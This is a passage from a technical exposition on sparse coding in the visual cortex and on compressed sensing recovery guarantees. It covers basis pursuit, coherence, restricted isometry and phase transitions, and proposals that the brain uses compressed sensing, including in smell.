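The algorithm also uses an approximation when it learns Φ. The ideal dictionary would maximize the probability of the observed patches, summed over all possible coefficients, but computing that sum would take too much computation. Olshausen and Field therefore use only the most probable coefficients for each patch. Olshausen justifies this by assuming that the noise is small, so that these coefficients contribute most of the sum.

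### The experiment on natural images

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, including overlapping ones, and it recovered the components each time. They then took 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Coarse patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance in such images, so they filtered the photographs before taking the patches to balance coarse and fine detail. The filter also removed the finest detail, where the square pixel grid causes artefacts.

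The dictionary had 192 directions, initially random. The algorithm updated them after every 100 patches, and they settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. Most of the resulting directions looked like short strips of light and dark at a particular place and angle, although the images had no labels and the algorithm had no instruction to look for edges. Together the directions covered the range of positions, angles and sizes.

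To compare the model with real neurons, Olshausen and Field also mapped its receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the region and pattern of light that affects its activity. It can differ from the learned direction φᵢ, which describes what neuron i adds to the reconstruction, because the neuron's activity also depends on the other neurons. Experimenters map receptive fields with small spots of light, so Olshausen and Field measured the model's response to single bright pixels. The receptive fields closely resembled the learned directions.

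| Measure | Before training | After training | Simple cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bandwidth | – | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 octaves |
| Average length divided by width | – | 1.3 | about 2 |
| Kurtosis of the coefficients | 7.0 | 20 | – |
| Entropy of a coefficient | 4.6 bits | 4.0 bits | – |

The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The rise in kurtosis shows that the learned directions allow a sparser description than random ones. Even random directions gave a kurtosis of 7.0, well above the Gaussian value, because the penalty makes the coefficients sparser for any dictionary.

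This experiment shows that sparseness and accurate reconstruction are together enough to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells. It does not show that the brain learned them this way. Olshausen and Field list what the model does not explain, including simple cells that prefer one direction of motion and the more complicated responses of neurons at later stages of visual processing.

Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focuses on overcomplete dictionaries. An overcomplete code is anatomically plausible, since V1 has more than 100 million neurons and the optic nerve has one million fibres, according to Beyeler and colleagues. Because the directions overlap, the penalty selects only those needed to describe a given patch. Each neuron's response then depends on which other neurons could describe the patch, so it is no longer a fixed weighted sum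 of the pixels. Olshausen and Field propose that this explains why real simple cells are slightly nonlinear.

### Independent component analysis

At about the same time, Tony Bell and Terry Sejnowski developed a closely related method using independent component analysis (ICA). ICA assumes that the data are sums of independent sources and looks for weighted sums of the data that recover them. Basic ICA has as many sources as inputs and no noise, so each y has exactly one x, namely Φ⁻¹y. The method therefore needs no search for coefficients, but it cannot set any of them to zero. It can only choose Φ so that they tend to be sparse.

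Sparse coding and ICA are mathematically equivalent only in a special case, though Graham calls them equivalent. Olshausen shows that they maximise the same probability if the noise vanishes and the dictionary has exactly as many independent directions as the input has dimensions. Basic ICA cannot learn an overcomplete dictionary.

ICA also finds small filters with a preferred angle in natural images, so the result does not depend on the details of Olshausen and Field's algorithm. However, this is not fully independent support for the theory, because the two methods assume nearly the same model of images. That model is also only approximate, because it assumes that the filters' coefficients are independent. Garrigues (2006) notes that the coefficients of filters lying along the same line are dependent, as one would expect when a long edge crosses several of them.

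Oriented filters may also give only a small gain in reducing redundancy. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compares ICA with PCA and with a randomly chosen transform that also removes correlations. The shape of the ICA filters gave no clear advantage. This weakens the argument that simple cells' receptive fields have their shape because it reduces redundancy. The argument from sparseness is less affected, because the learned directions in the 1996 experiment made the coefficients considerably sparser.

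### How a circuit could find the coefficients

Sparse coding requires the brain to solve a minimisation problem for each image. Christopher Rozell and colleagues showed in 2008 how a network of competing neurons could do this, in what they called a locally competitive algorithm. Each neuron has an internal state uᵢ, similar to the voltage of a biological neuron, which changes according to

τ duᵢ/dt = φᵢ·y − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ·φⱼ)xⱼ,

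where τ sets the speed and the neuron's output xᵢ is the soft threshold of uᵢ. The first term is excitation from the image, and the second is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero. The last term is lateral inhibition. Each active neuron suppresses the others in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between their directions. If the overlap is negative, it excites them instead.

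The directions φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example have an overlap of 0.6. For the input y = (3, 0), their dot products with the input are 3 and 1.8. With λ = 2, the soft threshold is 1, so without competition the outputs would be 2 and 0.8. The second neuron would be active only because its direction resembles the first neuron's. With competition, the first neuron's output of 2 inhibits the second by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The second neuron's state settles at 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, below the threshold, so its output is 0. The final outputs, 2 and 0, are the coefficients that minimise E.

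Olshausen and Field's equation for finding the coefficients also combines excitation with inhibition in proportion to overlap. Rozell's version has the advantage that its threshold silences weak neurons completely.

Learning is harder to implement in neurons than inference, because the update to φᵢ uses the error y − Φx, which depends on the directions of all active neurons. A real synapse probably has access only to the activity of the two neurons it connects. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) therefore introduces SAILnet, a network whose learning rules use only such local information. Inhibition between two neurons grows if they fire together more often than expected, and a neuron's threshold rises if the neuron fires too often. These rules keep activity sparse and uncorrelated. As a result, when neuron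 i is active, the other neurons contribute little to the error on average, so neuron i can learn almost as if it were the only active neuron. Trained on natural images, SAILnet reproduced the full variety of simple-cell receptive fields.

*On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* describes SAILnet as the only known algorithm that learns a sparse code for natural images using both spiking neurons and local learning rules. SAILnet removes an important objection to the theory that V1 uses a sparse code, which is that no plausible circuit could learn one, but it does not show that V1 contains this circuit.

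Another objection is that xᵢ can be negative in the original model, but a firing rate cannot. Beyeler and colleagues describe Patrik Hoyer's solution, which separates increases and decreases in light into two non-negative inputs and also requires activity to be non-negative. The patterns then cannot cancel each other, and the learned receptive fields resemble those in V1 more closely.

### Evidence from the visual cortex

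The resemblance between learned and measured receptive fields is the best-known evidence for sparse coding, but it is not exact. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites a comparison by Dario Ringach that found important differences between ICA components and simple cells in macaque monkeys. Other objectives produce similar filters. Graham points out that early image classifiers, trained on labelled images with no sparseness penalty, developed filters like those of sparse coding, which he takes as a sign that all efficient learning leads to sparseness. The similarity of these filters also makes the shape of a receptive field weak evidence about what the brain is optimising.

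Recording neurons' activity is a more direct way to test whether the visual cortex uses a sparse code. William Vinje and Jack Gallant (2000) recorded V1 neurons in awake macaques while showing them image sequences that imitated natural viewing. They varied the size of the visible patch from one to four times the diameter of the neuron's classical receptive field, the area in which a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire. Larger patches made the responses sparser and less similar between pairs of neurons.

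Competition between neurons would produce this result. A larger patch activates more neurons, which inhibit and silence those that are not needed, whereas the response of a fixed linear filter would not depend on anything outside its own region. But other forms of inhibition from the surroundings could have the same effect, including inhibition that only keeps total activity within limits. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for sparse responses than for the particular objective E.

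Graham cites large recordings from the mouse visual cortex by Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute, which also found highly sparse responses in every area and layer. Responses were sparse for every type of stimulus, including artificial gratings as well as natural scenes, so the sparseness may reflect a general limit on firing, for example because pulses use energy, rather than a dictionary adapted to natural images. Beyeler and colleagues similarly note that sparse activity does not by itself imply sparse coding. They also cite evidence that V1 is less sparsely active than researchers had thought, although it still codes stimuli efficiently.

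Experiments found no increase in sparseness as animals gained visual experience. This seemed to be evidence against the theory, since sparseness should increase if the brain learns by making its activity sparser. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* answers this objection convincingly with simulations. Both SAILnet and Olshausen and Field's algorithm could learn receptive fields like those in V1 while their activity became either more or less sparse, depending on the initial state. A network that starts out almost silent has to become more active to represent images at all. Changes in sparseness during development are therefore weak evidence for or against the theory.

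Graham discusses the further objection that if the visual system were organized to produce sparse codes, the retina should already contain oriented filters. Retinal receptive fields are mostly round. He replies that sparseness is only one of the visual system's several goals. The anatomy suggests a more specific answer, which is that the retina has to compress its signals to fit through the optic nerve, while V1 has many more neurons than inputs and can use a code in which most of them are silent.

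Stringer and colleagues (2019) examined a different property, the number of dimensions in the population's activity. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in V1 of mice viewing 2,800 natural images, and calculated the principal components of the responses. The variance of the nth component fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The simplest form of efficient coding removes all correlations, which would give every component the same variance. A code with only a few dimensions would have almost no variance after the first few components. The measured responses lay between these extremes. Stringer and colleagues argued that if the variance fell much more slowly, the code would be fragile, because tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in activity.

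Dean Pospisil and Jonathan Pillow reanalysed such data with a method designed for noisy recordings that contain more neurons than images. They found that the variance of the later components falls faster than 1/n, so the early components account for more of the response than the original analysis suggested. The two analyses differ on how many dimensions matter, but neither determines whether the code is sparse.

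Rotating a set of activity vectors leaves the variances of the principal components unchanged but can change how many neurons are active, as the 45° rotation described earlier did. Sparse coding assigns each coefficient to its own neuron, so testing the theory requires measuring the responses of individual neurons as well as the dimensions of the population's activity.

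## Compressed sensing and its recovery guarantees

Sparse coding looks for a sparse x that reproduces the data, but this x may differ from the one that generated them. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which the two must be the same. It starts from an easier problem, in which the feature directions are known. The task is to find x from the activation vector h = Φx and the matrix Φ when there are fewer units than features (m < n). In applications such as medical scanning, engineers design Φ. Klindt and colleagues point out that Φ is unknown for a trained network and that estimating it is a separate problem.

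### Why linear algebra is not enough

If Φz = 0, then x and x + z produce the same h. The vectors z with this property form the null space of Φ, which has at least n − m dimensions. With 4,096 features and 512 units, x can change in at least 3,584 linearly independent directions without changing h.

The usual way to choose among infinitely many solutions is to take the shortest one. If the rows of Φ are independent, this is

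x̂ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹h.

It is unique and quick to compute, but it usually makes nearly every feature active, as it did for the dark red in the colour example.

In that example, from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). The dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and the salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), have the same activation vector because they differ by (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is in the null space.

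### When a sparse solution is unique

If every nonzero vector in the null space has more than 2k nonzero entries, then h determines the k-sparse x uniquely. If two different vectors, each with at most k nonzero entries, produced the same h, their difference would be a nonzero vector in the null space with at most 2k nonzero entries, which contradicts the condition.

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, introduced the term "spark" for the smallest number of columns of Φ that are linearly dependent. A solution with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries is necessarily the sparsest, so counting a solution's nonzero entries can prove that no sparser one exists, without checking the many other candidates.

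Any two of the three colour directions are linearly independent, but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and the rule guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. Ruling out negative amounts extends this to k = 2, as noted earlier.

The spark cannot exceed m + 1, because any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent. Directions with random Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability 1. With 512 units, h then determines any x with up to 256 active features.

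Knowing that x is unique does not provide a practical way to find it. Trying every possible set of active features is impractical because there are about 4.6 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 12 features out of 4,096. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every Φ and h. Computing the spark requires a similar search.

### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit replaces the number of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values:

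minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to Φx = h.

This problem is convex. We can turn it into a linear program, which standard software can solve, by writing each entry as xᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ and vᵢ non-negative, and minimising the sum of all the uᵢ and vᵢ. The directions should have equal length, because longer ones need smaller coefficients and the method would otherwise favour them.

The colour example shows why this tends to give sparse answers. If the amounts of red, green and blue are coordinates in three-dimensional space, all the solutions for one h form a line parallel to (1, 1, 1). The vectors whose Euclidean length is at most c form a ball. Those whose absolute values sum to at most c form an octahedron whose six corners lie on the axes. If each shape grows from the origin until it touches the line, the ball touches it at the point nearest the origin, where usually all three coordinates are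 nonzero. The octahedron touches it at a corner, where one coordinate is nonzero, or on an edge, where two are. With more features, the solutions form a higher-dimensional flat set, but the sparse vectors still lie on the corners and edges of the corresponding shape.

The octahedron does not always touch the line at the true x. For a colour with amounts (r, g, b), basis pursuit finds the t that minimises |r + t| + |g + t| + |b + t|, which means subtracting the median of the three amounts from each. If amounts cannot be negative, it subtracts the smallest amount instead.

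| True x | Basis pursuit | Basis pursuit without negative amounts |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 2/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 0, 0) | (1/3, 0, 0) |

The method always recovers single colours correctly. It recovers mixtures of two colours correctly only if it rules out negative amounts, and it always recovers salmon as dark red.

A similar argument gives the general condition. If x is active on a set of k features, any other solution can be written as x + z, where z is a nonzero vector in the null space of Φ. Inside the set, adding z lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the sum of z's absolute values there. Outside the set, where x is zero, each entry of z raises the sum by its full absolute value. Basis pursuit therefore returns x if, for every such z, the absolute values of any k entries add up to less than half of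 ‖z‖₁. This condition is called the null space property, and it is also necessary for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse x. In the colour example, one entry of (1, 1, 1) makes up a third of the total and two entries make up two thirds, so the property holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. The property is hard to check when Φ is large.

### The coherence guarantee

Coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between two directions of length 1, is much easier to compute, and it leads to a sufficient condition. Let Φz = 0. The dot product of φᵢ with Φz is then zero, so

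zᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ·φⱼ)zⱼ.

No overlap exceeds μ, so |zᵢ| ≤ μ(‖z‖₁ − |zᵢ|), which rearranges to |zᵢ| ≤ [μ/(1 + μ)]‖z‖₁. Any k entries of z therefore hold at most kμ/(1 + μ) of the total. This is less than half if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Under this condition, x is the sparsest solution and basis pursuit finds it. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give a similar proof and show that the same condition suffices for a simpler method that selects directions one at a time. For the three colours, μ = 1/2, so the condition is k < 1.5, the same limit found above.

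The guarantee is weak for larger dictionaries. With n = 4,096 and m = 512, the lower limit on coherence given earlier, known as the Welch bound, is √(3,584/2,096,640), or about 0.041. The guarantee then requires k < 12.6, so it covers at most 12 active features for any arrangement of the directions. For random directions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.23, and the guarantee covers only two active features.

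When n is much larger than m, the Welch bound is close to 1/√m, so the largest k that the guarantee can cover is about √m/2. Doubling the number of active features covered therefore takes four times as many units. Shi and colleagues stress that this is a limit on what can be proved from coherence, and that recovery may succeed for much larger k.

Bruckstein and colleagues tested how far basis pursuit works beyond the coherence guarantee. They drew a random Φ with 100 rows and 200 columns. Its coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only k = 1, while its spark implied that solutions with up to 50 nonzero entries were unique. For each k, they generated 100 sparse vectors with random positions and Gaussian values, then tried to recover them from h. Basis pursuit succeeded for every k up to 26.

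Part of the gap arises because the proof assumes the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as μ and all the interference adds up. In most sums, overlaps of different signs partly cancel. But some dictionaries do have bad cases at about the level that coherence predicts. Suppose h is a recording of 256 sound samples and the dictionary contains 256 spikes, each at a single moment, and 256 pure frequencies. Its coherence is 1/16. A row of 16 equally spaced spikes is also a sum of 16 pure frequencies, so two vectors with 16 nonzero entries each produce the same h, and no decoder can distinguish them. Vectors like these are rare. In simulations that Bruckstein and colleagues describe, basis pursuit usually succeeded with this type of dictionary when the number of active entries was less than about a quarter of the number of samples, which would be 64 here.

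### Nearly orthogonal directions

Accounts of superposition often cite the fact, noted earlier, that exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions fit in m dimensions. It follows from the same reasoning as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns random projections that nearly preserve distances. For two random directions of length 1, the probability that their overlap exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Since n directions form fewer than n²/2 pairs, the probability that any pair exceeds ε is below n²e^(−mε²/2). This is at most 1 if

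n ≤ e^(mε²/4),

so a set of that size with all overlaps within ε must exist. For m = 512 and ε = 0.3, the formula gives about 100,000 directions. Doubling m to 1,024 gives about ten billion.

This result concerns the number of directions and does not guarantee that their sums can be decoded. A coherence of 0.3 guarantees recovery only when at most two features are active. If ten other features are active at value 1, their interference on a feature could reach 3, three times the value of an active feature.

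Recovery can fail even when the directions are nearly orthogonal by most standards. For example, 12 directions in 11 dimensions can point to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of the colour triangle. Every pair has an overlap of −1/11, or about −0.09. But all 12 sum to zero, so activating all of them gives the same h as activating none, and activating the first six at value 1 gives the same h as activating the other six at value −1. The coherence guarantee covers k < 6 here, and recovery fails at k = 6, so no better guarantee based on coherence alone is possible.

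### Restricted isometry

Whether a decoder can separate sums depends on how groups of directions combine, which pairwise overlaps do not fully determine. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced a condition on groups. In the form that Bruckstein and colleagues use, Φ has the restricted isometry property for k features, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖Φx‖₂ ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖₂

for every x with at most k nonzero entries. Multiplying such a vector by Φ then roughly preserves its length.

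To recover k-sparse vectors, the property has to hold for 2k features, because the difference between two k-sparse vectors can have 2k nonzero entries. If δ is below 1, a nonzero difference cannot map to zero, so two different k-sparse vectors always map to different outputs. Candès and Tao showed that if δ is at most 0.41 for 2k features, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x exactly.

In the colour example, the vector (0, 1, 1) has length √2 ≈ 1.41 and maps to the sum of the green and blue directions, which has length 1, so its length is multiplied by 0.71. The vector (0, 1, −1) maps to their difference, which has length √3, so its length is multiplied by 1.22. The other pairs behave the same way, so the property holds for two features with δ ≈ 0.29, and the theorem guarantees that any single colour can be recovered. The property fails for three features because (1, 1, 1) maps to zero.

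Checking the property directly would mean examining every group of 2k directions. For random matrices, a probability argument avoids this:

1. Take one fixed group of 2k random directions. Once m is several times larger than k, the probability that some combination of them violates the length limits falls exponentially with m.
2. The number of such groups is at most (en/2k)^(2k), where e ≈ 2.718. Its logarithm is 2k ln(en/2k).
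3. If m exceeds a large enough constant times k log(n/k), the exponential fall in the first step outweighs the number of groups, and probably none of them violates the limits.

So m of order k log(n/k) is enough. This central result of compressed sensing grew out of work in the mid-2000s by Candès, Justin Romberg and Tao and by David Donoho. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, the first of these results, announced in 2004, applied to measurements at randomly chosen frequencies and allowed k up to about m/(log m)⁶. Later proofs improved this bound and covered Gaussian matrices.

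The required number of units, m, now grows almost in proportion to k, rather than to k² as in the coherence guarantee, and only logarithmically with the number of features, n. Keeping n directions nearly orthogonal, with a fixed bound on their overlap, requires m of order log n, so decoding sums of k directions takes roughly k times as many units. If the decoder could search every set of k features, 2k units would be enough to make the sparse solution unique.

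The constant that "of order" leaves out matters in practice. Klindt and colleagues plot the boundary m = k log(n/k) for the widths of several real networks and note that they omit constant factors. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, this boundary allows about 157 active features out of 4,096 for 512 units, about 50% more than basis pursuit can usually recover.

### The phase transition

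Donoho and Jared Tanner found the exact limit of basis pursuit for random Gaussian directions. It depends on the number of units per feature, m/n, and the number of active features per unit, k/m. For each value of m/n there is a critical value of k/m. As the problem grows with both ratios fixed, the probability that basis pursuit recovers a random sparse vector tends to 1 if k/m is below the critical value and to 0 if it is above. This abrupt change is called a phase transition.

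When there are half as many units as features, the critical value of k/m is about 0.39. In the experiment with 100 units and 200 features, this predicts a limit of about 39 active features. The success rate fell steeply between about 30 and 60 active features, rather than all at once at 39, because the change is gradual in a problem of this size.

When n is much larger than m, the critical number of active features is approximately

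k ≈ m/(2 ln(n/m)).

By this formula, basis pursuit can usually recover about 50 active features out of 86,000 with 512 units, or 25 out of 14 million. Halving the number of active features squares the ratio n/m that the units can support. A network can therefore have very many possible features only if very few of them are active at once.

With 4,096 features and 512 units, n/m is only 8, and the approximation gives a limit of 123, which is higher than the exact curve's value of about 104. If features are never negative and the recovery method uses this constraint, the limit rises to about 135. The table compares the limits for this case.

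| Limit with n = 4,096 and m = 512 | Largest k | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence guarantee, random directions | 2 | every k-sparse x |
| Coherence guarantee, lowest possible coherence | 12 | every k-sparse x |
| Phase transition of basis pursuit, random directions | about 104 | most k-sparse x |
| Uniqueness, random directions | 256 | every k-sparse x, but only with an exhaustive search |

The guarantee from the restricted isometry property also applies to every k-sparse x, including the hardest to recover, but the proofs that random matrices have this property hold only for k much smaller than the phase transition allows. The phase transition is therefore a better guide to typical performance, provided that the directions behave like random ones and nothing makes hard-to-recover combinations of features especially common.

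### Noise and approximate sparsity

In practice, h = Φx + e, where e is noise or anything else the model leaves out. A solution that satisfies h = Φx exactly would also fit the noise, and would usually have about m nonzero entries. If ‖e‖₂ ≤ ε, one can instead minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖h − Φx‖₂ ≤ ε. For a suitable λ, this is equivalent to minimising the penalised objective used in sparse coding.

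Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, begin by noting that this kind of problem is unstable in general, so a little noise can change the answer a great deal. They show that enough sparsity and a favourable dictionary prevent this. If k < (1 + 1/μ)/4, the estimate x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖₂² ≤ 4ε²/(1 − μ(4k − 1)).

The guarantee with noise allows about half as many active features as the one without noise. For 4,096 features and 512 units with the lowest possible coherence, it covers up to six active features. The error is at most 2.7ε with three active features and 9.0ε with six.

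As before, typical results are much better than the guarantee. Bruckstein and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 units and 200 features, adding noise one tenth as long as the signal. They counted a trial as successful if the error in x was no longer than the noise. Basis pursuit did very well with up to 15 active features, although the formula above does not cover even one.

The restricted isometry property gives stability for larger k. It also covers vectors that are only approximately sparse, with a few large entries and many small ones. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candès, Romberg and Tao bound the error by

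C₁ε + C₂‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k,

where xₖ keeps the k largest entries of x and sets the others to zero, and C₁ and C₂ are moderate constants. If x is exactly k-sparse, the second term vanishes. Otherwise the error grows in proportion to the sum of the small entries, so the guarantee weakens gradually as x becomes less sparse.

The estimate x̂ can have a small error and still have the wrong set of active features. If the bound is 2.7ε, a feature with a true value of 2ε may be missing from the estimate, and an inactive feature may appear with a value of 2ε. The active features can be identified reliably only if their values are clearly larger than the possible error.

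## Compressed sensing as a theory of brain communication

Some neuroscientists have proposed that the brain uses compressed sensing to communicate through fewer nerve fibres, much as engineers use it to take fewer measurements. In this proposal, the fibres between two areas carry a short list of measurements, h, from which the receiving area recovers a longer sparse vector, x.

### Coefficients and measurements

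In classical sparse coding, each neuron's activity is one coefficient xᵢ, so the neuron is silent unless the image contains its pattern. In the compressed-sensing proposal, some neurons carry entries of h instead. Each entry is a weighted sum of many coefficients and means little without the other entries.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 neurons in an area are active, and that 100 fibres leave the area, each summing the activity of a random tenth of the neurons. A fibre is silent only if all its inputs are silent, which happens with probability of about 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. So about 65% of the fibres are active, compared with 1% of the neurons. Losing one fibre slightly weakens the information about 100 features but removes none of them, while losing one neuron removes a feature. If this wiring behaves like random Gaussian directions, the approximate formula for the phase transition gives a limit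 of about 22 active neurons, so a decoder could recover the ten.

One brain can use both kinds of code. *Adaptive compressed sensing* (Coulter, Hillar and colleagues, 2009) proposes that each cortical area computes with a sparse code, sends a compressed version of it to other areas, and expands what it receives into a new sparse code. *Deciphering subsampled data* (Isely, Hillar and Sommer, 2010) uses this scheme to predict that neurons with long-range axons should fire less sparsely than those with only local connections.

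### The argument from bottlenecks

Isely, Hillar and Sommer start from three facts about the fibres that connect brain areas. Chemical gradients guide growing fibres to roughly the right place, but genes probably do not specify the exact synapses. Two connected areas often have far fewer fibres between them than either has neurons. The two areas also usually differ in size, so the receiving area cannot copy the sender's activity neuron by neuron.

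Random measurements would suit these conditions, because compressed sensing works with almost any random wiring and needs few fibres if the signal is sparse. Classical sparse coding suits them less well because, as Coulter and colleagues point out, its neurons need access to the whole input, and many models also require each neuron's incoming connections to match its receptive field exactly.

A bottleneck alone is weak evidence for compressed sensing. *Sparsity and Compressed Coding in Sensory Systems* (2014) suggests that the small number of fibres in the optic nerve, the best-known bottleneck, may be an adaptation to the sparseness of natural images. But the retina can also manage with far fewer fibres just by pooling neighbouring points. There is little pooling near the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest and there are only one or two photoreceptors per ganglion cell (the neurons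 whose axons form the optic nerve).

Isely and colleagues also cite experiments in which surgeons redirected fibres from the retina to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, in newborn animals. Cells in the auditory cortex then developed responses typical of the visual cortex. This supports the idea that a receiving area learns to interpret whatever input it gets, but the same result would be expected without any compression.

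### A receiver that learns its own dictionary

Let y be an image patch, Φ the dictionary in which it is sparse, and A the wiring, a matrix with one row per fibre. The fibres then carry

h = Ay = AΦx.

An engineer knows both A and Φ, but a brain area has access to neither. Coulter and colleagues therefore introduced adaptive compressed sensing, in which the receiver applies sparse coding directly to h. It learns a dictionary Θ for the compressed data using Olshausen and Field's algorithm, with h in place of the image patch. This can work because h is itself a sparse sum of the columns of AΦ. If learning succeeds, Θ contains these columns in an arbitrary order and scale. A later section discusses when such a dictionary is unique.

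The receiver still cannot reconstruct the image. Even if it knew A, it could not recover the dictionary Φ from the product AΦ, because A has a null space and many dictionaries therefore give the same product. Isely and colleagues argue that communication between brain areas does not require reconstruction, since the receiver only needs the sparse coefficients.

They tested the scheme on artificial patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each the sum of eight striped patterns from a set of 256. Random wiring reduced the 256 pixels to 128 measurements. After learning, 95.4% of the receiver's codes used exactly the right eight components, and with small coefficients removed, all of them did. The result is impressive because the receiver had to learn the directions. With known directions, the problem would be easy, since the phase transition for 128 random measurements of 256 features lies at about 50 active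 features. They computed the receiver's reconstructions separately, using some uncompressed images. Without noise, these were much less exact than those of ordinary compressed sensing, but the two methods were about equally accurate over a wide range of noise levels.

Natural images are only approximately sparse, so no method can recover them exactly. Coulter and colleagues compressed patches of 144 pixels to 60 measurements and expanded these into the activities of 432 neurons in one area. They then compressed those activities to 60 measurements and expanded them again in a second area. Both areas developed smooth, oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells. Reconstructions from either area preserved the main structure of the image, though less well than classical sparse coding of the full image.

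Neurons that receive scrambled input can still have smooth receptive fields. Suppose that the receiver recovers x and that the coefficients have mean zero and are uncorrelated. An experimenter who averages xᵢy over many images gets φᵢ multiplied by the average of xᵢ², because the contributions of the other patterns cancel. The measured receptive field is therefore the original pattern φᵢ, whatever the wiring. The neuron's excitation, however, is θᵢ·h, so its incoming connections give the pixels the weights AᵀAφᵢ (Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged), a scrambled version of φᵢ. Lateral inhibition between the neurons corrects for the scrambling. Without compression, A is the identity matrix, and the connections match the receptive field.

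Receptive fields like those in V1 therefore cannot show whether a neuron's input was compressed. The neuron's direct inputs could show this, because adaptive compressed sensing predicts that they differ from its receptive field. Coulter and colleagues acknowledge that the direct inputs from the thalamus to V1 neurons match those neurons' receptive fields "with some precision". This is evidence against thorough random mixing at that stage, so connections between cortical areas are better candidates for compressed sensing.

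### Local wiring and macaque receptive fields

In these models, every fibre may draw on every pixel, but a real ganglion cell receives input only from a small region of the retina. Fallah, Willats and colleagues (2020), in *Learning sparse codes from compressed representations with biologically plausible local wiring constraints*, tested whether the scheme works with local wiring. They again compressed 256 pixels to 128 measurements, but in their most restricted models each fibre drew on only 16 neighbouring pixels. They compared two arrangements:

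- In a block-diagonal matrix, the pixels form separate groups, each with its own fibres. Here there are 16 groups, each with 16 pixels and eight fibres.
- In a banded matrix, each fibre's group of pixels is shifted slightly from that of the previous fibre, so neighbouring fibres share inputs, as neighbouring ganglion cells do.

The researchers prove that if the dictionary consists of Fourier patterns (stripes that cover the whole image) and there are at least Ck(log k)²(log n)² fibres for some constant C, then any k-sparse code for the compressed data is, with high probability, equivalent to the original one. The theorem does not apply directly to their experiment, because it requires (k + 1) · n!/(k!(n − k)!) examples, which is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ for k = 8 and n = 256, and they trained on 80,000 patches. It also assumes Fourier patterns, which spread over all the blocks, whereas a small edge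 may fall within one block, where only eight fibres measure it.

The learned receptive fields still looked like those learned from uncompressed images. On patches from two new photographs, neither compression nor local wiring changed the value of the sparse coding objective much.

Fallah and colleagues also compared the models' receptive fields with Dario Ringach's recordings from macaque V1, fitting each receptive field with a striped pattern that fades away from its centre. The models covered a range of shapes broadly similar to that in the monkeys, but their receptive fields were generally smaller and less symmetric. The difference in symmetry was statistically significant for the uncompressed model, the fully random wiring and the block-diagonal wiring, but not for the banded wiring. However, the banded model did not differ significantly from the other two compressed models, so the comparison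 gives only slight support to overlapping local wiring in particular, though it does show that local wiring is compatible with the theory.

### Smell

In smell, the compression takes place at the receptors. Animals can smell perhaps 10,000 or more kinds of molecule, called odorants, but flies have only about 50 types of receptor, humans about 300 and mice about 1,000, according to *What the odor is not* (2019). Most receptors respond to many odorants. Natural odours are also sparse. Food odours, for example, typically contain 3 to 40 kinds of molecule, according to *Disorder and the neural representation of complex odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2017). In the model h = Φx, the vector x lists the concentrations of all odorants, and h lists the responses of the receptor types.

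Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated odor mixtures using the measured responses of 24 types of fruit fly receptor neuron to 110 odorants. They assumed that the responses to a mixture's components add up, which is reasonable at low concentrations, and tried to recover the mixtures with a standard compressed-sensing algorithm. It succeeded for 67% of mixtures with up to five components. The 110 odorants can form more than 100 million such mixtures. The phase-transition formula gives a limit of about eight components, but it is only a rough guide for such a small problem.

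They counted a trial as a success if the average squared error per odorant was below 0.01, with concentrations ranging from 0 to 2. They call this threshold stringent, but a trial would still succeed if the algorithm missed one component with a concentration of 1 and got everything else right, because the average error would be 1/110, or about 0.009. They report that other thresholds led to the same conclusions.

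Randomly reassigning the measured responses among receptors and odorants did not affect decoding, which suggests that it doesn't matter which receptor binds which odorant. The real receptors also did much better than simulated receptors that each responded to only five odorants. This is a weak comparison, though, because with 24 such receptors, about a third of the odorants would activate none of them.

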